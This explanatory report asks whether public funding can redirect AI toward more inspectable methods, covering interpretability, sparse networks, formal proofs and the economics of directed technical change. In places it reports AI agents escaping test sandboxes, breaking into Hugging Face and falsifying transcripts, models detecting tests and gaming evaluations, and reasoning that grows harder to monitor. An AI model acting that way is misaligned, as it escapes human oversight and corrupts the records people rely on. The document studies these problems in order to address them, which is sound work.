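# Can public funding redirect AI progress toward safer and more inspectable methods?

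## What would it mean to redirect AI toward safer and more inspectable methods?

Since the 1950s, researchers have tried several different ways of building artificial intelligence (AI), computer systems that do tasks that otherwise need human judgement, such as translating a text or writing a program. The dominant method is now the large neural network, which companies train on huge amounts of data and whose inner workings remain largely obscure even to the people who make it. Because companies pay for most of that work, they also mostly decide which methods get better. Some researchers and officials want governments to fund research into methods that people can more easily inspect, verify or trust. Such projects range from building better instruments for examining existing systems to replacing those systems altogether, and their chances of success differ accordingly.

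### How today's leading systems come about

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food delivery app, where customers can tip the driver because somebody programmed that in. A neural network is made differently. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, which engineers call neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. The connections between neurons vary in strength, and each strength is a number called a "weight". Data enters as numbers, each layer transforms what it receives from the layer before, and the last layer gives the output.

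Training a network means repeatedly showing it examples, measuring its errors and adjusting its weights to reduce them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the network, partly with smaller and more specific sets of examples and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Most leading systems share one architecture (the plan by which the parts of a network connect), the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input that matter most for the task. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The architecture, training methods, hardware and people's skills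 all fit together, and the following sections call this combination a "paradigm".

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designs the rules for training its models but not the specific behaviours that result, as its *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains. Amodei, borrowing a phrase from his colleague Chris Olah, says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Their makers can look up every weight but cannot explain precisely why those billions of numbers produce one answer rather than another. Interpretability research tries to explain this in terms people can understand.

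For years, most interpretability researchers thought the main obstacle was that many individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The favoured explanation, "superposition", was that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by mixing them together. Anthropic's researchers tried to separate these concepts with sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing that looks for combinations of neurons with a single clear meaning. They found more than 30 million such combinations in one medium-sized commercial model. Amodei guessed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts.

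In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish this picture, said in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was wrong. He reported preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model. He counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and estimated that roughly 90% had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% made no sense yet. An automated project that he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found fewer than 2% of neurons interpretable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and grants that the figures depend on the threshold for what counts as one job.

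Other specialists were unconvinced. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) names Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among those who dispute the claim. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the claim little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. The two sets of numbers may conflict less than they seem to. Naming what one neuron responds to falls far short of explaining how millions of them together produce a false answer, and safety needs the second kind of explanation. The dispute matters for public funding because, if Cammarata is right, the present paradigm is far more inspectable than almost anyone believed in 2025, and the case for paying for a different one is weaker.

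### Safer and inspectable are different properties

A safer system is less likely to cause serious harm, whether by malfunctioning, being misused or acting against its makers' intentions. An inspectable system is one whose reasoning or behaviour people can examine and check, for example by reading its internals or checking a proof about it. Formal verification provides such a proof, showing mathematically that a system meets a written specification.

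A system can be readable and still be dangerous, like a computer virus written in tidy, well-commented code. The same is true of "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. OpenAI reports that these steps currently give useful evidence of behaviour such as deception. An engineer who finds a plan to deceive in them has inspected the system successfully but has not made it less deceptive. Proving that a system meets its specification doesn't guarantee safety either, because the system can still do harm if the specification leaves out a hazard.

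People can also rely on methods they can't fully inspect. Amodei notes that AI has improved the prediction of protein and DNA sequences, but the patterns behind the predictions are often hard for people to understand. A laboratory can rely on such a tool because its predictions keep matching experiments, much as most people trust aspirin because of its track record.

Safety and inspectability are worth pairing mainly because a track record is getting harder to establish for the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so good behaviour under test is weaker evidence than it used to be. Models' written reasoning may also be becoming less useful as evidence. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than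 earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Inspecting a model's internals provides evidence about safety without relying on test behaviour or written reasoning, though somebody still has to act on what they find.

Inspectability also has some value of its own. Mortgage lenders in some places must by law be able to explain their decisions, which rules out an opaque system however accurate it is. Inspectability comes in degrees, so a funder will usually be choosing between more and less inspectable systems, and the more inspectable one may perform worse or cost more. Researchers call the extra cost or lost performance a safety tax when it comes from making a system safer.

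### Three degrees of redirection

Proposals to redirect AI differ in how much of the present paradigm they would leave standing:

- Degree 1: better tools for inspecting the present paradigm. Companies go on building the same networks, and researchers get better at examining them.
- Degree 2: changes to architecture or training within the paradigm. The systems are still large neural networks that learn from data, but developers build or train them differently so that people can check them more easily.
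- Degree 3: a different paradigm, in which most of a system's ability comes from something other than a large trained network.

An experiment at Anthropic illustrates degree 1. One team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several other teams tried to work out what was wrong with it. According to Amodei, more than one team succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Lindsey says that by late 2026 the company regularly used the same kind of tool to investigate real misbehaviour after the fact.

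For degree 2, OpenAI's "sparse" networks are a clear example. In a normal network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's researchers trained small language models while forcing the great majority of weights to zero, which left each neuron with only a few dozen connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do a given job, such as closing a quotation in Python code with the right mark, single or double. For that job, they isolated a handful of components that detect which mark opened the text and copy it to the end. This small circuit still worked when the researchers removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections. The explanation is unusually complete, but the behaviour is very simple. At a fixed size, the sparser models were also less capable. Leading models have trillions of weights,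 and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that growing sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable remains a challenge.

The expert systems of the 1980s, which stored the knowledge and rules of thumb of human specialists, are a historical example of degree 3. A user could in principle follow such a system rule by rule from question to answer. But handwritten rules worked badly for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, which people can do but cannot explain, and trained networks have since done far better. Few people who favour a different paradigm want to return to expert systems. In a change this large, almost none of the chips, data or training skills that companies have built up would carry over.

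The line between degrees 2 and 3 is not always clear. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a much older method of searching through possible moves. A reasonable rule of thumb is that a project belongs under degree 2 if, like AlphaGo, it still needs a trained network and the hardware and expertise that go with one.

### Direction, speed and lock-in

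Technical change has a direction as well as a speed. The direction is which of several possible technologies gets improved. Amodei compares AI to a bus that people can steer but not stop. A government that opens a computing centre to all AI researchers probably speeds up progress without changing its direction much. If it instead reserves the same chips for work on verification, it may change the direction, provided the researchers would otherwise have worked on something else.

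Redirecting progress gets harder as one technology gains a lead over its rivals. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) illustrates this with the car. Early cars ran on steam, electricity or petrol, and petrol won. As more petrol cars were sold, it became more worthwhile to open filling stations, train mechanics and refine the engine, which made the next buyers more likely to choose petrol too. An engineer who later had a good idea for an electric car had to compete with decades of refinement and a fuel pump in every town. Economists use the term path dependence when earlier choices shape which technologies are worth developing later. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which a challenger (here, the electric car) cannot catch up with the incumbent (the petrol car) without outside help, even if the challenger would be better.

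Neural networks have benefited from something similar. Many of the main ideas date from the 1950s to the 1980s, but they became practical at scale only in the 2010s, in good part because video games had created a market for graphics chips that happened to suit neural networks. Their success then attracted investment in more data and computing infrastructure, which improved the networks further.

A long lead does not prove lock-in, however. Petrol may well have been the better choice for most drivers in 1910, before anyone counted the damage from emissions, and neural networks lead today partly because they do things no other method has done. Showing lock-in requires arguing that a rival technology would be better with comparable investment, which is hard to establish when the rival has never received it.

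Path dependence also affects the three degrees unequally. It most hinders a shift to a different paradigm and hardly affects better inspection tools, because they apply to the systems that companies already build. Such tools may even strengthen the current paradigm by removing one reason to seek alternatives. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, an advocacy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, presents this as an advantage because understanding the most advanced systems would lower the barriers to using them in high-stakes work. Someone who thinks the current paradigm is fundamentally unsafe would see it as a drawback.

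### What governments can pay for, and what would count as success

A grant pays researchers for a project they have proposed, while a state laboratory employs them directly. The state can also provide free computing time, which matters more in AI than in most fields because experiments on large models need chips that few universities can afford. A prize goes to whoever reaches a stated goal. The state can also buy products, and can commit to buying them before they exist. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy something if someone makes it to a stated standard. Tax credits lower the tax bills of companies that spend on research. The Federation's memo proposes most of these for interpretability, along with research agreements between companies and federal laboratories.

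These instruments differ in who chooses the direction. With grants and laboratories, officials or their advisers choose the line of work. With prizes and purchasing, they set the goal and leave the method open, which requires a measurable goal. The memo proposes that federal agencies prefer more interpretable systems when buying AI, but acknowledges that the ranking this requires is hard to define at present. A general tax credit lets the company choose, so it mostly speeds up what the company was already doing. The memo's proposed credit, by contrast, would go only to firms that conduct or invest in interpretability research or adopt interpretable systems.

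Three tests of success follow, and they can give different verdicts on the same programme:

- Papers: researchers publish work in the favoured direction.
- A working method: someone shows that the technique does its job on a realistic task at a known cost, and others can repeat it.
- Adoption: companies use the method in leading systems.

Papers are the easiest result to count but the weakest evidence of a change in direction, since researchers can relabel existing work to suit a funder. Adoption matters most for safety, because the largest risks come from the most capable and most widely used systems. Some banks and operators of safety-critical equipment avoid today's AI because nobody can set firm limits on its errors. They could be the first to adopt a more checkable method, even if it remained well behind on general ability. OpenAI's work on sparse networks has produced papers and, for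 very simple tasks, some progress toward a working method. The networks are far from adoption, and OpenAI itself says that ordinary dense networks are fundamentally more efficient to deploy.

Public money played no stated part in that project, which complicates all three tests. A programme's achievement is its additionality, meaning the research that happens only because of public money. The risk is crowding out, where the state pays for work that companies would have done anyway. This risk seems greatest for degree 1, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have their own interpretability teams. But companies' priorities change, and Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted from the long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks toward work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025)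 had reported a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Grants are more promising for the long-range work that both companies have cut back than for the practical tools they now favour.

Funders can also misjudge a method by testing for adoption too early. Anyone who had applied that test to neural networks in 1990 would have called them a failure.

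## Which methods are the candidates, and how far behind are they?

Tools for reading existing models mostly fall short because they explain too little of what a model does. Networks designed to be readable explain a great deal, but they are much weaker or more expensive than today's leading systems. Proofs about software used to be far too expensive for most purposes, but they have become much cheaper since AI systems began writing them.

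### Reading the models that already exist

As a network processes a text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which hold the results of its computation so far. Researchers can record activations as easily as weights, but they are just as hard to understand.

In May 2026 a team at Anthropic published a way to translate a language model's activations into English (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They train one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation resembles the original, so the description has to carry information about it. In its safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic used the method to find cases where the model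 internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

The method leaves the examined model unchanged, so performance does not suffer. Its weakness is that the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does not directly reward true descriptions. In principle, the two copies could come to use words in a way that a human reader would misunderstand. The team therefore checked its audit findings with other techniques.

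Lindsey says Anthropic turned toward this sort of practical work partly because the need is immediate. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. They may not be able to learn this from its written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team is therefore working on monitoring activations directly and on tracing unwanted behaviour back to its causes.

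Some of the most prominent sceptics of fully understanding models work in interpretability themselves. Nanda, Smith and colleagues changed course at Google DeepMind after concluding that most existing techniques struggle with large models that act over many steps in complicated settings. In his talk about the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The useful tool in that study was fairly crude. Researchers did not need a full account of the network to find a pattern in the activations that went with recognising a test, suppress it, and check whether the model still behaved well.

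Time is another problem. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites Amodei's 2025 estimate that reliably understanding models' internals could take five to ten years, and leading models are changing much faster than that. The memo also notes that editing a fact in a model, or making it forget something, often worsens its performance elsewhere, so researchers who find where a model stores something may still not be able to change it without side effects.

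OpenAI's paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* also raises the possibility that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, more funding would not help much with understanding them completely. Partial understanding could still be useful, just as a blood test can reveal an infection without a full theory of the body. The main disagreement is over whether such partial signals will stay reliable in models whose training happens to reward hiding things.

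An incident in July 2026 could have tested this. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, reviewed the published reports and found no sign that anyone had examined the main model's internals. The outside investigators, from the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, could not run the model themselves and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. METR found that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and could not rule out better forgeries. The incident shows why evidence from inside a model would be valuable, but it reveals little about whether today's tools could have supplied it, because nobody seems to have tried them.

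### Networks built to be readable

In the sparsest of OpenAI's sparse networks, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The researchers used 20 tasks, including closing quotations and closing lists in Python code. A list that contains another list has to end with two closing brackets instead of one. The researchers found that one component of the model detects opening brackets, another averages that signal over the preceding text, and a third turns the average into a yes-or-no decision.

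The model relies on an average that shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers predicted that a long enough list would make it close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary networks of similar ability. Knowing the mechanism let the researchers predict a failure, which is a better result than a plausible story about what a component does.

For a given level of performance on such tasks, the circuits in sparse networks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary ones. But sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than ordinary networks of comparable ability. This is partly because AI chips multiply full grids of numbers very quickly but gain little speed when a sparse network's zeros are scattered at random. Better software and training methods could probably eliminate only some of the extra computing. Even at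 100 times more computing, a leading system would cost tens of billions of dollars to develop.

OpenAI's researchers therefore suggest using sparse networks to interpret ordinary ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with small translators between the matching layers. They changed the sparse model's record of whether a quotation had opened with a single or a double mark. When they translated that change into the dense model, it became much more likely to choose the wrong closing mark. A company could train a sparse model this way for only a narrow subject, such as deception, which would cost far less than explaining everything a model does. The method would then belong under degree 1.

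Concept-bottleneck models offer another way to make a network readable. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) includes a system that grades knee arthritis from X-rays. The network first estimates features that doctors recognise, such as bone spurs, and then works out the grade from those estimates alone. A doctor can see which features drove the result, correct a wrong one and get a new grade. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues applied the idea to language. Their models were competitive with ordinary ones at classifying texts. Generating text is harder because no list of named concepts covers everything a sentence might need, so their text generator also has an unlabelled channel. This channel makes the model more fluent, but a reader can no longer be sure that the named concepts fully explain the output.

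A cheaper option is to keep the written reasoning of existing models readable, since companies already produce this text and monitoring it needs no new architecture. Falsified transcripts show that this evidence is fallible, but Henry quotes OpenAI's judgement that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face if it had been running in July.

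Commercial pressure may work against readable reasoning. A model that reasons in text has to put each step into words and then read them back, which takes time and loses information. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), from researchers at Meta and elsewhere, describes a model that instead feeds its activations straight back in as the next input. So far, companies have given up almost nothing to get readable reasoning, because it was a by-product of how they made their models more capable. If reasoning without text turns out to be much more efficient, a company that keeps its models' reasoning in words will be giving up efficiency for safety, and competitors may not do the same.

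### Hybrids, proofs and an AI without goals

Unlike airliners and nuclear plants, large neural networks come without evidence that dangerous failures will be rare. In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the New Lines Institute, an American think tank, Carchidi (2026) argues that this keeps them out of the most sensitive uses. At a minimum, he asks for accurate answers, and for the same answer whenever the input is the same. Language models fall short on both. He also cites a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that knocked out traffic signals. Some of Waymo's self-driving cars stopped in the street, and the company halted its service for the day. Carchidi thinks that higher benchmark scores will not produce the missing guarantees, and that machine learning may have to change enough to count as a new paradigm.

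Carchidi's preferred successor is neuro-symbolic AI, which combines trained networks with explicit rules, logic or search. In a car, for example, a network might recognise objects in the camera image while written rules decide when to brake. An engineer could prove that the car always brakes when the network reports a pedestrian within a certain distance, but that proof wouldn't show that the network detects every pedestrian. Carchidi wants the US government to put $1.5 billion into such research over five years. Much of his evidence, though, concerns the unreliability of language models rather than the performance of hybrids, so it supports looking for alternatives more strongly than it supports choosing this one.

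A more ambitious plan, "guaranteed safe AI", requires a proof before anyone acts on a system's output. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes its three parts:

- a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI can affect
- a specification of which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification within that model.

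An AI that ran an electricity grid might submit each schedule with a proof that no power line would exceed its limit. The neural network that drew up the schedule could remain opaque, because a verifier would reject any schedule without a valid proof. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop this approach. It suits grids better than most things because engineers can describe the flow of electricity with equations, while nobody has equations for what a patient will do after getting medical advice.

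Software also suits formal verification, since the rules of a programming language define exactly what a program does. Even so, proofs used to take a lot of work. The developers of seL4, the small core of an operating system, spent 20 person-years and wrote 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). CompCert, a program that translates code into machine instructions, took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

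In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used open-source libraries. The researchers started with existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Anthropic Is Developing a Technique for Formally Verifying Existing Software with AI* (2026, in Russian) explains that they automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input up to a certain size would cause a failure. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and while writing them Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

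According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), these proofs cover only 239 ways into the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will not crash or misuse memory, but they might still calculate a wrong answer.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, wants to remove a different source of danger, the AI's goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. People could read the theories. They could also use the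 system as a guardrail on another AI, blocking any planned action that it rates as too likely to cause harm. The paper is a research plan and offers no trained system to compare with leading models. Critics may doubt that a system can become very good at science without learning to plan, since choosing a good experiment is a kind of planning.

Most of these "alternatives" still need a large trained network. The network recognises pedestrians for a neuro-symbolic car, drafts the schedule that a verifier checks, and would probably do the learning inside a Scientist AI. By the AlphaGo rule of thumb, they belong closer to degree 2 than their supporters suggest. They are easier to fund than a wholly new paradigm because they can reuse much of the hardware and many of the skills companies already have, but they also inherit some of the network's opacity.

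The available measurements differ too much to rank the methods on a single scale.

| Method | What a person can check | Measured cost or gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating activations into words | What a model represents at a given moment | No performance loss in the examined model, but two further copies to train | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Sparse networks | The full mechanism behind a very simple behaviour | 100 to 1,000 times more computing for comparable ability | *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* |
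| Software proofs by human experts | That a program meets its specification | 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code | *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* |
| Software proofs by AI | That a program does not crash under stated conditions | About 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions | OpenNET |

There seem to be no comparable figures for neuro-symbolic hybrids or Scientist AI at the scale of leading models. The penalty for sparse networks is known, but a funder can't assume that the unknown penalty for these two methods is smaller.

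### How fast the incumbent is moving

All these gaps are measured against methods that keep improving. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

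At 13-fold a year, costs fall by a factor of 100 in about 1.8 years and 1,000 in about 2.7. If sparse networks benefited fully from the same improvements and their penalty stayed constant, they would reach any given level of ability at a given price two to three years after ordinary networks. That delay might be acceptable to a bank that cannot use an opaque system at all, but hardly to a company trying to build the most capable model. If sparse networks shared in none of the improvements, they would fall a further 13-fold behind every year.

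The calculation is rough because Epoch AI's figure combines cheaper hardware, better methods and lower prices, whereas OpenAI measured only computing. OpenAI also tested small models trained on Python code, and nobody knows whether the penalty would grow or shrink in larger ones. Still, the calculation shows that a funder should ask how much a challenger can benefit from the incumbent's progress. A method that runs on the same chips and learns from the same data will stay roughly the same distance behind even if its own researchers achieve little, but one that needs its own chips and training methods has to improve very quickly to avoid falling further behind.

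The leading paradigm may also be speeding up. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) used these figures to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computing that go into it, would suggest a slowdown. The figures come from a single company and concern its models' predictions of its own code, so they do not establish that every ability is improving seven times faster. But they give no reason to expect the leading paradigm to stall while its rivals catch up.

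### Can stronger AI help its challengers?

Rapid progress in general AI also gives challengers better tools, most obviously for writing proofs. Mathematicians had expected it to take several years to formalise Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check each step. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic did it in 11 days with an internal research model. Several dozen AI agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems with limited, high-level guidance from people. A first attempt had failed, and the agents succeeded after Anthropic gave them an open-source tool for planning their next steps.

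Interpretability research is also benefiting from automation. OpenAI's researchers took roughly a working day to explain each circuit by hand, which is impractical for a model with thousands of behaviours. A follow-up study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), uses language models to automate part of this work, and tries to explain individual weights across all the training data instead of on one task at a time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their translation method to AI agents and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents without the method, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment. Human teams at Anthropic had done much the same exercise only about a year earlier.

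So the gap is closing quickly for proofs about software, and perhaps for the routine parts of interpretability. But as proofs have become easier to produce, another difficulty has emerged. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to the specification and the mathematical model behind it. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells such expertise, so they have an interest in the claim. But the cryptography company Succinct reached a similar conclusion from its own trial, described in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*. The main bottleneck for people was preparing the definitions and theorem statements, which a human auditor has to read line by line. The team spent most of its time rewriting Claude's definitions until they were legible.

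A mistake at this stage can make a valid proof worthless. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI's mathematical work did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed, so the computer had checked proofs of something else. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field and says that AI has made formal verification mainstream. He still has little confidence when he hears that a system has been formally verified, because verified systems can have bugs.

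A correct proof of the right statement may not bring understanding either. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines. Six separate proof checkers accept it, but according to Novaknown, nobody can explain why it works. A proof that nobody can explain may be good enough for a grid operator who wants assurance that no power line will overload, but someone who wants to know what an AI system is trying to do needs a different kind of evidence.

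Proofs about an AI's output also leave the AI itself as opaque as before. Because "crash" has an exact meaning, Claude can prove that a library will not crash. No one has written an equally exact definition of deception, or of helping a user without harming anyone else, and a proof checker cannot supply one.

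## Why does research flow to the technology that is already ahead?

A researcher who makes today's leading language models 1% cheaper to run helps every company that sells them, while the same improvement to a sparse network helps almost nobody because almost nobody uses one. Economists who study how this difference in reward steers research have focused mostly on energy, where coal, oil and gas had a long lead over solar and wind power. Their best-known model estimates how much support a lagging technology needs, but some of its assumptions fit AI poorly.

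### Two technologies and a fixed number of scientists

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes one final product from two inputs, say electricity from coal and electricity from the sun. Coal is the incumbent and has better machines, but using them pollutes. Solar power is the challenger. The elasticity of substitution, written ε, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If ε is 3, a 1% rise in the challenger's relative price cuts its use, relative to the incumbent's, by about 3%. Inputs are substitutes if ε is above 1 and complements, like cars and tyres, if it is below 1.

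Each period runs as follows:

1. Every scientist chooses one of the two technologies. The total number of scientists never changes, so whoever joins one side leaves the other.
2. The scientist works on a randomly chosen machine of that technology and has a certain chance of improving it by a set percentage.
3. A successful scientist holds a patent on the better machine for one period and collects the profit.
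4. When the patent ends, anyone can build on the better machine without paying.

Scientists go where they expect the most profit, which depends on three effects:

- Productivity: a 10% improvement adds more output if the machine was already good. This favours the incumbent.
- Price: weaker machines make a more expensive product, so whatever extra a better machine produces sells for more. This favours the challenger.
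- Market size: when the inputs are substitutes, workers move to the more productive technology, so a better machine finds more users there. This favours the incumbent.

In the basic model, the price and productivity effects cancel out, so market size determines where research goes. When the technologies are substitutes, research therefore goes to whichever is ahead, unless the other is much easier to improve. The lead then grows, which gives the next scientist even more reason to work on the leading technology. This path dependence arises even though every scientist is choosing sensibly.

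### How much support a challenger needs

A government can change the scientists' choice by subsidising research on the challenger or taxing the incumbent's product. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, put both into one equation, where c stands for the clean challenger and d for the dirty incumbent:

Πc / Πd = (1 + q) × (1 + τ)^ε × (ηc / ηd) × [(1 + γ·ηc·sc) / (1 + γ·ηd·sd)]^(σ − 2) × (Ac / Ad)^(σ − 1)

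The symbols mean the following:

- Πc and Πd are the profits a scientist can expect from working on the challenger and on the incumbent. If the ratio is above 1, scientists choose the challenger.
- q is the research subsidy, as a share of profit. A q of 0.5 adds half as much again to what a successful scientist earns.
- τ is the tax on the incumbent's product, as a share of its price.
- ηc and ηd are a scientist's chances of success with each technology.
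- γ is the proportion by which a success improves a machine.
- sc and sd are the shares of all scientists working on each technology.
- Ac and Ad are the levels the two technologies had reached by the end of the previous period.
- σ equals 1 + β(ε − 1), where β is the exponent on labour: 1% more workers raise an input's output by β%, other things equal.

Suppose scientists are equally likely to succeed with either technology, β is 2/3, and ε is 3, the upper end of the range of estimates that Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite for clean and dirty energy (2 to 3). Then σ is 1 + 2/3 × 2, or about 2.33, and the exponent on the technology gap is about 1.33. The term in square brackets stays close to 1 as long as technology improves only modestly in a single period, so the result depends almost entirely on the gap between the technologies.

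A challenger at a quarter of the incumbent's technology level then earns 0.25^1.33, or about 16%, as much from research. Its product sells for 2.5 times the incumbent's price, which raises its research returns a little, but only 16% as many people work with its machines. To attract scientists, policy has to raise the challenger's relative returns about sixfold.

| Challenger's level relative to the incumbent | Research returns relative to the incumbent | Support must multiply returns by | Tax that would do it alone |
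|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 40% | 2.5 | 36% |
| One quarter | 16% | 6.3 | 85% |
| One tenth | 5% | 22 | 178% |
| One hundredth | 0.2% | 464 | 674% |

A tax works at a lower rate than a subsidy because the equation raises the tax term to the power of ε. If the challenger's technology is a quarter as advanced as the incumbent's, a research subsidy alone would have to add more than five dollars to every dollar of profit. With a 50% tax on the incumbent, the subsidy would only have to add about 90 cents.

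Nobody seems to have estimated ε for rival AI methods, so these multiples can't be applied to them directly. But in the model, profits from research are proportional to a technology's total sales, so a challenger with a hundredth of the incumbent's sales needs its returns multiplied about a hundredfold, whatever ε is. Methods such as sparse networks have practically no sales, so a subsidy set as a percentage of profit would do almost nothing for them. A government would have to pay for the research directly or create some demand first.

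### Delay, and how long support has to last

Without a policy, the incumbent improves every period while the challenger stands still. In the worked example, each doubling of the incumbent's lead multiplies the necessary support by about 2.5. If a government waits while the challenger falls from a quarter of the incumbent's level to an eighth, it has to multiply returns by 16 instead of six.

Catching up also takes longer. The economy grows more slowly while scientists work on the weaker technology. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this slowdown by how many periods the economy needs, after the switch, to grow as much as it would have grown in one period without it. With five-year periods and growth of 2% a year, their formula gives about five periods if the challenger starts at a quarter of the leader's level and about 11 if it starts at a tenth.

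How much this matters depends on the assumptions. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that a ten-year delay costs the equivalent of 8.5% of consumption if ε is 10 and people discount the future by only 0.1% a year. If ε is 3 and the discount rate is 1.5%, the cost is 0.04%. The direction of the effect is reliable within the model, but its size is so uncertain that we can't safely conclude "act now or pay far more later" from the theory alone.

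When two technologies are substitutes, temporary support can redirect research permanently. Once the challenger is ahead, the market-size effect works in its favour and scientists keep working on it without a subsidy. The support may still have to last a long time. A challenger that starts at a quarter of the incumbent's level and improves by 2% a year takes about 70 years to catch up, even if every scientist works on it. AI improves much faster than power stations, so catching up could take far less time, provided the incumbent does not improve in the meantime.

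Redirecting research may not be enough to stop the harm. Better clean technology makes people richer, and they then buy more of everything, including coal power. If ε is above 1/β, which is 1.5 in the example, the shift from dirty to clean production outweighs this extra demand, and temporary research support can eventually stop the growth of pollution. If ε is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after all the scientists have left it, and the government has to regulate it permanently.

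When the two technologies are complements (ε below 1), research goes to the lagging one even without a subsidy, because the economy needs both and the scarcer one commands a high price. A temporary subsidy then has no lasting effect on where scientists work. Pollution grows along with the economy, and in this model only an end to growth prevents disaster.

### Why a tax and a subsidy work better together

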